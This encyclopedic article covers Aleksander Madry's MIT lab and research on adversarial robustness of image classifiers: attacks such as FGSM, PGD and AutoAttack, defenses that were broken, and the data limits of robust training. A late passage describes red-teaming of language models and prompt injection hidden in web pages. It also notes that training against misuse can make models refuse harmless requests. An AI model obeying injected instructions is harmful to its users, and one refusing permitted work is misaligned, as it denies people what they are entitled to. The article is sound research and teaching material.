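# Aleksander Madry's MIT lab and its research on adversarial robustness

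## The lab, its center at MIT and the problem of adversarial examples

Aleksander Madry's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studies why machine-learning systems fail on inputs that someone has altered very slightly, and how to train systems that fail less. The group works within MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). It mostly studies image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "truck". A change too faint for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel a picture, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. The group is best known for a 2017 paper on a training method called projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training and a 2019 paper arguing that adversarial examples come from real but fragile patterns in the data.

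### The group and the Center

Madry (Mądry in Polish) came to the subject from algorithms. According to the March 2020 MIT News profile *Doing machine learning the right way*, he studied physics and computer science at the University of Wrocław, then wrote a doctoral thesis at MIT in which he solved several long-standing problems in graph algorithms. He spent a year at Microsoft Research and three years at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne before joining the MIT faculty in 2015. People on campus were then excited about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. "It seemed to work, but no one actually understood how and why," he told MIT News, and his group began running experiments to find out.

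Students and young researchers did much of the work. Aleksandar Makelov, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Adrian Vladu wrote *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* with Madry. The paper went online in June 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2018, so some accounts give the later year. Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Tsipras, Logan Engstrom, Brandon Tran and Madry wrote the 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Several of the same people, joined by Hadi Salman, built the group's software library, "robustness".

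In an interview with Martineau (2018) in *3Q*, Madry described the agenda as a move from average-case to worst-case performance. Researchers had spent years getting algorithms to do well on typical inputs. He wanted to know how well they do on the least favourable ones, and "what other features might we need to sacrifice" to improve that performance. CPS-VO's *SaTC* gives more detail in its description of a research grant that ran at MIT from August 2018 to July 2021. The project had three parts: the theoretical limits of robustness, the strengths and weaknesses of adversarial training (already "the current dominant approach"), and classifiers whose robustness a computer can formally verify. It also planned public challenges in which outsiders could try to break the models.

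The MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning grew out of this work. Madry and colleagues set it up within the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a university-wide research initiative. Its exact founding date is unclear, but in March 2020 MIT News described it as recently founded. Its stated goal is machine learning that is "safe, robust, and reliable enough" for people to use with confidence in the real world. The center aims to address random data corruption as well as deliberate attacks, and to make systems that people without expertise can understand and work with.

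There is little evidence of what the Center does today. MIT CSAIL's *Chandler Squires*, a graduate student's page from August 2024, lists Madry as the Center's lead and seven other people as attached to it. MIT CSAIL's *Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML)*, an entry updated in January 2026, repeats the mission statement. These pages show that CSAIL still lists the Center, but they don't establish that it has an active programme under its name. The group's papers are a better guide to what its members have been doing.

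From about 2022, those papers turned towards tracing a model's predictions back to its training data. *Datamodels* (2022), by Ilyas, Sung Min Park, Engstrom, Guillaume Leclerc and Madry, trained many models on random subsets of a dataset and fitted a simple function that predicts a model's output on one test input based on which training examples its subset contained. *TRAK* (2023), by Park, Kristian Georgiev, Ilyas, Leclerc and Madry, estimates the same kind of influence from the gradients of a few trained models, which makes it practical for large networks.

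### Madry's public role

In March 2023 Madry testified on artificial intelligence before the US House subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. His witness biography, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT*, lists him as Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing, director of the Center and co-lead of the MIT AI Policy Forum.

Later that year he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and set up its Preparedness team, which evaluated models for "catastrophic risks" before release. In July 2024 the company moved him to research on reasoning. Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Madry was working on a "very important research project". A spokesperson said he would have a bigger role in the research organization. But The Information, which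 broke the story, cited a person who had seen the internal announcement and thought the new post much less prominent. The change came less than a week before Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that safety remained a related part of Madry's job.

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026. He planned to start a venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarizes a report in The Verge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team Madry had founded. OpenAI denied this and said that separate research leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety. On 23 October 2026, the Argentine daily La Nación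 reported in *Prioridad central* (2026) that Madry was returning to OpenAI to work with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist.

Madry was still an MIT professor at the time of the 2024 reassignment, and an October 2024 MIT CSAIL page, *Logan Engstrom*, shows him leading a project on reliable and robust machine learning. His present standing at MIT is less clear, as is how he has divided his time between the university and the company since his return.

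### Classifiers, losses and gradients

The group's technical work rests on a few easily stated ideas. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. A computer stores it as a list of 3,072 numbers, x, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier turns x into ten scores, one for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters, θ, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. There are often millions of them.

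A loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the classifier does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual loss converts the classifier's scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is about 0.05 if that probability is 0.95, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the loss rises as one number increases while the others stay fixed. Standard training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, ∇θL, and repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss across many pictures. The same calculation can be run with respect to the input. With the parameters held fixed, ∇xL gives the loss's response to a small change in each pixel value. An attacker can use this gradient to nudge the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and make the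 classifier fail.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues did something close to this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared in December 2013. They took pictures that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. The changes were hardly visible. In one set of illustrations, a well-known network for classifying photographs labels every altered picture an ostrich, whatever it shows. More surprisingly, many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a separate part of the data. Researchers call this transfer. It suggests that the weakness is not specific to one network, and a 2019 paper from Madry's group offers an explanation for it.

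Researchers had attacked learned classifiers before Szegedy and colleagues did. They had studied the evasion of spam filters since at least 2004, and Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on several kinds of classifier, also in 2013. The new finding was that the best image networks of the day, which seemed to recognise objects nearly as people do, were so vulnerable.

### What the attacker may do

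"Robust" means little until one says against what. A threat model is a statement of which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. The change itself, the perturbation, carries the symbol δ, so that the classifier receives x + δ in place of x. Most of the literature limits δ by a budget, ε, in one of two ways:

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. The attacker may change all of them at once.
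- Under an ℓ2 budget, the straight-line length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), may not exceed ε. The attacker may spread the change thinly or concentrate it.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. The images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that budget shifts each by only 2.3 levels, but the attacker could instead use it all to shift a single value by half its range. A model that withstands attacks within one budget may therefore fail under the other.

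Neither budget measures how different two pictures look to a person. Rotating a picture by a few degrees leaves it looking the same, but changes many pixel values enough to exceed both budgets. Members of Madry's group showed in 2017 that small rotations and shifts alone can fool a classifier. Researchers still use the two budgets because they are easy to compute with, and because any sensible definition of robustness ought to include changes this small. Withstanding these changes is a minimum requirement for a secure system.

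A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but secrecy is weak protection. The attacker can send queries and estimate the gradients from the answers, or train a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it and rely on them to fool the original model too. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used a substitute to attack a commercial image-recognition service, which mislabelled 84% of their adversarial examples.

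Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. If one attack fails to find a harmful perturbation of an image, another might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a defense look more effective than it is.

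### One step up the slope

The search by Szegedy and colleagues was slow. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed a much faster attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient and one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Each pixel value goes up by ε if increasing it raises the loss, and down by ε if increasing it lowers the loss.

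For small changes to the input, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each change δᵢ times its slope gᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and +ε, and each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. FGSM is therefore the best possible attack if the loss is a straight-line function of the input over the whole budget. Where the loss curves, FGSM is only a good guess. In the best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence, then labelled an altered version "gibbon" with 99% confidence, although the alteration was less than two brightness levels in a standard image file.

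Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear case to explain why such tiny changes do so much. Suppose a classifier has two classes and computes a single score by multiplying each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by a weight and adding up the results. A positive score means "cat", a negative one "dog". Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker have the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314. To push the score down, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. A single change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.0314, about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 changes push the same way:

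3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A picture that scored +0.5, a cat, now scores about −0.46, a dog, and no pixel has changed visibly. (The true shift is a little smaller if some values already sit near 0 or 1 and have no room to move.)

Random noise of the same size does almost no harm here. If each value goes up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less than under attack. This is why a classifier can correctly label a grainy photograph but misclassify an image with a perturbation that looks no worse. The gap widens with more inputs because, with weights of the same size, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows only with its square root.

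The linear example shows how vulnerability to adversarial examples can arise, but real networks are not linear, so it does not establish how much of the vulnerability in deep networks has this cause. It also does not explain why a network would learn weights that an attacker can exploit, a question the 2019 paper addressed.

### Defenses before mid-2017

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a defense along with their attack. They generated FGSM examples during training and trained the network to classify those correctly too. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89% to 18%. This was an early form of adversarial training, and its weakness was that the network learned to resist only the attack it had seen. In May 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that a network trained on one-step examples can learn a loss that curves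 sharply around each picture, so that the gradient at the picture itself is a poor guide to which changes would fool the network. FGSM then fails, even though harmful perturbations still exist close to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues found many of them by taking a small random step before the gradient step.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, had a similar history. They trained one network, then trained a second on the softened probabilities that the first gave to each class. In their tests, this cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defense the next year. Distillation had made the final network's scores so large that the computed gradient often rounded to zero, which left existing attacks without a direction to follow. When Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores and a new loss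 function, their attacks succeeded every time. In May 2017 they tested ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all.

In each case the defenders had tested their method mainly against existing attacks, and an attacker who knew the defense could design a new attack. The alternative was to prove mathematically that no perturbation within the budget could change the network's answer. By early 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues had a program for this, Reluplex, but they demonstrated it on networks of about 300 units for aircraft collision avoidance, far smaller than those people were using to classify photographs.

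## The 2017 training method and how it has stood up to attack

By mid-2017, several well-known defenses had failed against attacks that their designers had not tried. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead first defined what a robust classifier has to achieve against every perturbation within a size limit, and then looked for a way to train one.

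### The min-max objective

Standard training makes the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average. Madry and colleagues changed one thing: an attacker gets to alter each picture before anyone computes the loss. The objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. In the inner maximization, the attacker takes the network as fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss on a given picture the most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. If the trainer could bring that average close to zero, almost no picture would have a harmful perturbation within the budget, however the attacker searched for one.

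Abraham Wald had studied objectives of this form in statistics from 1939, and three groups had applied them to adversarial examples in 2015. Those groups mostly solved the inner problem by treating the loss as linear and taking a single step, much as FGSM does, which left their networks open to attacks that take many steps. They took this shortcut because a deep network's loss, as a function of the input, has a great many separate peaks, and a search that climbs from one starting point may end on a low one.

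### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD is the standard tool for such a search. (The name refers to descent on minus the loss, so the attack climbs the loss itself.) It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
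3. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇xL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

With a budget of 8, a pixel whose value is 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and a higher value raises the loss, steps of 2 move it to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection holds it at 108. If the slope later changes sign because other pixels have moved, the pixel goes back down to 106. FGSM can't make this correction because it measures the slope once and jumps the full distance. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation when it exceeds the budget.

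### From an attack to a training method

Training now requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters θ. This looks hard to compute because changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst, and that perturbation is found by a search, so there is no formula for it to differentiate.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, solves this problem. If the loss is smooth enough and a single perturbation δ* maximizes it, the gradient of the maximum equals the ordinary gradient at δ*, with δ* held fixed. A tiny shift in the perturbation doesn't increase the loss at its maximum, so only the direct effect of the parameters matters. The method is therefore to attack each picture in the batch, hold the altered pictures fixed, and take a normal training step on them.

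Real networks break the theorem's assumptions. Their most common units output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, which puts kinks in the loss. Madry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only a local peak in the loss, which may not be the highest. They argue that this peak is the highest within some smaller set of perturbations, so the training step at least reduces the loss on the adversarial example PGD found.

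Madry's group missed a third difficulty. They stated as a corollary that training against any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Fabian Latorre and colleagues showed that this can fail when several perturbations tie for worst. For example, if one perturbation gives a loss of 1 + θ and another gives 1 − θ, they tie when θ is zero. Training against the first then lowers θ, which raises the loss from the second above 1 and so increases the worst-case loss. The case for the method is therefore mostly empirical. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

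The method takes much more computation than standard training, which runs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. In the conference version of the paper, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) note that a PGD attack of k steps adds k more forward and backward passes, so training takes k + 1 times as long. They used seven steps on CIFAR-10, which means eight times the computation, and 40 on MNIST.

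### The 2017 experiments

The method depends on PGD solving the inner problem well. To test this, Madry and colleagues ran PGD on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The attack ended on many different peaks, about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the budget, but the loss values at those peaks clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand all such attacks. They conceded that an isolated, much higher peak might exist, but claimed that gradient methods would have trouble finding it.

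PGD training required larger networks than standard training did. On MNIST, Madry's group started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks assigned every picture to the same class when trained against PGD, although standard training made them accurate. Robust training has to separate a box around every point rather than just the points themselves, which takes a more intricate boundary than small networks can represent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, attributed part of the problem to the training objective. A full PGD attack can push a training example so far into another class's region that fitting it worsens the fit to ordinary pictures. They stopped each attack soon after the network made a mistake, and reported better standard accuracy with competitive robustness.

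The CIFAR-10 results for the larger of two networks, with a budget of 8 levels, show what the choice of training attack does:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row quantifies the known weakness of one-step training. The network in that row would appear more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones if it were tested with FGSM alone.

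On MNIST, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are visible, and the limit is close to 0.5, at which an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey and make the task meaningless. The robust model classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack listed, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. A comparable network with standard training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

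Madry and colleagues called the 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 "significant" but "still far from satisfactory". Both robust models reached 100% accuracy against PGD on their training images, so optimization was not what limited the CIFAR-10 result. The CIFAR-10 network had trouble with new images, and failed on more than half of them under attack.

### Outsiders try to break it

The lab invited attacks on its models through the *MNIST challenge* (2017) by Madry, Makelov and colleagues, and soon afterwards through a *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) with the same format. It published its training code and network design but kept the parameters secret, and entrants submitted altered copies of the test set. The best MNIST entry in this black-box phase reduced the model's accuracy to 92.76%. On CIFAR-10, nobody beat the lab's own opening entry, which reduced accuracy to 63.39%.

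The lab then released the parameters and opened white-box leaderboards. On MNIST, the model's accuracy started at 89.62%, measured against PGD with 50 restarts. By August 2021, after nearly four years of submissions, the best attack had lowered it to 88.00%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.71% by August 2018, and most of that drop came from restarting PGD ten times, which lowered it to 45.21%. Within the ℓ∞ budget, the conjecture about PGD has held up to within a couple of percentage points. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so lies outside the conjecture, lowered accuracy on MNIST only to 88.25%.

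Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a tougher comparison in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examining nine defenses that one conference had accepted that year. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, as defensive distillation had, for example by adding a processing step with no usable slope or by randomly altering the input. Athalye and colleagues replaced the unusable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and averaged over the randomness. This broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. Four of the seven, when used on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

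PGD training was one of the two defenses that did not rely on this flaw, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget. The other, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% at about half that budget. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the claims of Madry's group. They did warn that others had found adversarial training hard to apply to ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs, and that training on ℓ∞ examples gave only limited protection under other measures of distance.

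Their study required expert effort for each defense. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a strong test suite with fixed settings, so a defender cannot pick weak ones. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD that maximize different loss functions, an attack that looks for the smallest change causing a misclassification, and Square Attack. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Measured accuracy is a little lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of moderate size, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, measured 49.68% under 20-step PGD and 46.63% under AutoAttack. The same network with standard training scored zero on both. The PGD test thus overestimated the PGD-trained network's robustness by about three points, a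 small error compared with the collapse of the other 2018 defenses.

### Where the protection stops

None of these figures is a proof. The min-max objective would give a guarantee if someone solved it exactly, but PGD only searches.

The protection also doesn't extend far beyond the budget used in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) took an MNIST model trained at 0.3 and raised the attack to 0.4, which cut its accuracy from 91% to 15%. A CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell more gradually, from 53% at 8/255 to 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. Training from scratch at the larger budgets failed, but starting from a model trained at a smaller budget worked and gave 90% on MNIST at 0.4. Shaeiri and colleagues also trained models that seemed to resist budgets of 0.5 and more, but a perfect attacker could grey out every digit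 at those budgets, so a good score there can only mean that the attack is failing.

The sharp drop on MNIST is explained by the robust network's first layer. Madry and colleagues found that this layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of these set pixel values below a threshold to zero. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives the thresholds for the model in the lab's challenge as roughly 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. A black pixel has the value 0, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise it to 0.3 at most, so the filters still output zero. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can exceed the two lower thresholds, and this defense no longer works.

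The same thresholds invalidated one of the paper's claims. In 2017, Madry and his coauthors reported that the MNIST model, though trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, also kept "quite good accuracy" under ℓ2 perturbations as long as 4.5. They also remarked that changes of this size could confuse a person, which should have raised suspicion about the result. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 2 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero below the threshold, so PGD gets no signal that pushing the pixel further would help.

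Attacks that searched longer, or ignored gradients, did far better. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) shows an altered handwritten 0 that the model misclassifies as a 5. The attack needed a perturbation of length 4.4 after 1,000 iterations, but only 2.1 after 10,000. Schott and colleagues' *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) described the model as highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes and to changes confined to a few pixels, and as not much better than converting each picture to pure black and white. Tramèr and Boneh found cases where an attack without gradients succeeded in a direction perpendicular to the one PGD had explored.

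Madry's group accepted the correction. In a later revision of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, they wrote that PGD had overestimated the model's ℓ2 robustness and that a gradient-free attack showed it to be "significantly more brittle", though still more robust than a standard network. Athalye and colleagues had missed this, although a black-box attack beating a white-box one is a clear sign of a useless gradient by their own criteria. When a defense claimed security on several datasets, they tested it only on the hardest, in this case CIFAR-10.

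### Do small budgets describe real attackers?

Some critics accept the measurements but question their value. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) produced examples that looked barely altered even though their pixel changes far exceeded the challenge's limit of 0.3 per pixel. They concluded that the ℓ∞ limit is a poor measure of what people notice.

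Justin Gilmer and colleagues went further in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that real attackers seldom need to keep a change invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker who is free to choose the input can try unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The robust CIFAR-10 model is more vulnerable to that attack than the standard one, because it misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 4.8%. Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) took up the same concern with a contest in which attackers could submit any image of the target classes, altered or not.

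Madry and colleagues had never said that the ℓ∞ budget captures everything, and they listed better notions of visual similarity as future work. They argued that without a precise statement of what the attacker may do, nobody can tell whether a defense has succeeded, and researchers keep replacing one trick with another. They likened considering only gradient-based attackers to the practice in cryptography of assuming that an adversary has limited computing time. They also made their claim more cautious, changing a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary" in the first abstract to one against "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the conference version.

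The record supports the method used by Madry and colleagues. Because they stated both claims exactly, outsiders could check the ℓ∞ claim to within a couple of percentage points and clearly refute the ℓ2 claim. But this doesn't show that they chose the class of attacks a bank or a carmaker should worry about, and on that question Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger argument. Javier Rando and colleagues review the same history in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They treat small perturbations as a toy problem, and find it sobering that a decade of work has made only slow progress even on that.

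### The same idea in language models

Developers of large language models were still using a looser form of the min-max idea in their safety training in 2025 and 2026. The inner problem is to find inputs that make the model do something it should refuse to do. People do part of this search, and other models, sometimes trained for the purpose, do much of the rest. The outer problem is to train the model to respond safely to the inputs found, after which the search starts again on the updated model. Google DeepMind described this kind of training for its Gemini models in 2025, and OpenAI described it for its web-browsing agent in December of that year. Both companies aimed to stop the model from obeying instructions that a third party had hidden in a web page or a message.

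PGD does not carry over directly to text because words can't be changed in small steps. Some researchers approximate it by perturbing the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, within a set limit, and training the model against the result. Just as adversarial training can lower standard accuracy, training a model hard against misuse may make it refuse harmless requests.

The problem for language models can't be defined as precisely as the one for image classifiers. A user may type anything, so there is no natural ε to limit how far an input can be changed. Deciding whether an answer is harmful also takes judgement, while a classifier's answer can be checked against the picture's label. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes the newer problem less clearly defined, harder to solve, and harder to evaluate, because when a search through possible inputs fails, researchers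 learn even less about the attacks it missed.

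## What robust training costs, what robust models are good for, and the software library

The CIFAR-10 network that Madry's group trained in 2017 correctly classified all of its training images under PGD attack, but fewer than half of new images. A gap that wide usually means a network was trained on too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that, in a case simple enough to analyse completely, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification.

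### One example or many

Their Gaussian model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs made of d numbers. The typical input is θ for the first class and −θ for the second, and the entries of θ are about 1 in size. Each example is its class's typical input plus independent random noise of size σ in every entry. σ may grow in proportion to d^¼, so the noise can be much larger than the signal.

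A single labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with an error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a list of weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each entry by the matching weight, adds up the products and takes the sign of the total. Most of each weight is noise, but because this noise is unrelated to the noise in the new input, the products of the two mostly cancel in the sum. They leave about σ²√d, while the signal adds up to about d. The signal therefore outweighs the noise if σ is a small enough multiple of d^¼.

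An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can defeat this classifier by shifting every entry by ε against the sign of its weight. Noise makes each weight about σ in size, so the attack changes the sum by roughly εσd, which exceeds the signal once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the attack then fails if n is larger than about ε²σ². Because σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples has to grow as ε²√d.

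Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice and that no method can succeed with far fewer. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than always guessing the same class. Quadrupling the number of input entries roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same perturbation budget, although one example is still enough for standard accuracy.

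The extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of input. In a second data model, every entry is +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and then needs no more examples than standard classification. On real MNIST digits, adding a thresholding step to an ordinary network gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. The 2017 network had learned such thresholds by itself, so its success on MNIST is a poor guide to harder datasets.

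### Unlabelled and generated pictures

People do not need to label the additional pictures. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues, Schmidt among them, took 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the large collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used an ordinary classifier to predict the labels and added the pictures to adversarial training. Their network reached 59.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. They also proved that unlabelled examples can make up for the shortage of labelled ones in the Gaussian model.

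Later groups replaced the photographs with the output of diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated pictures. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real CIFAR-10 pictures alone and 73.6% with generated pictures alone, while standard accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. The best mixture, nine parts generated to one part real, added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy over generated pictures alone.

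This result is surprising because the recipe trains the diffusion model without additional real data, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning method, including one that first builds a generator, so generated examples could not get around it in the Gaussian model. On CIFAR-10, however, generated examples raised robust accuracy by almost 17 points. The original 50,000 training images must therefore have held enough information for much more robustness than networks were getting out of them, which means the shortage of data was a limit of the training method rather than the absolute limit that the theorem describes.

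### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated where this approach ends. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. For perfect generated pictures, one of their fitted formulas for the loss becomes

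L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. The fits suggested that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters then beat it by about one point using the same amount of computation. The best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

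The fitted E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Better algorithms could reduce this computation, but the ceiling exists because attacks can make the labelled object unrecognisable. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had misclassified, and could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them. Some of these pictures no longer showed a clear object, and others convincingly showed another class.

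If people classified all the remaining test pictures correctly, which is a generous assumption, their average would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The panel was also small, with only three raters, all from the same team. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is the right target at this budget. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79.5%.

### The best figures in 2026

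Researchers compare robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined its 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found that the highest robust accuracy was 75.28%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, had reached that figure without training a new network, by adding a filter before each activation function in the 73.71% network. The filter replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average, which blocks many of the small shifts an attacker relies on.

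| CIFAR-10 model | Extra training pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Hundreds of millions generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Amini and colleagues | None beyond the 73.7% network's | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The last 1.6 points may be overstated because the filter's gradient is zero within the range it blocks. The same flaw undid many earlier defenses. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

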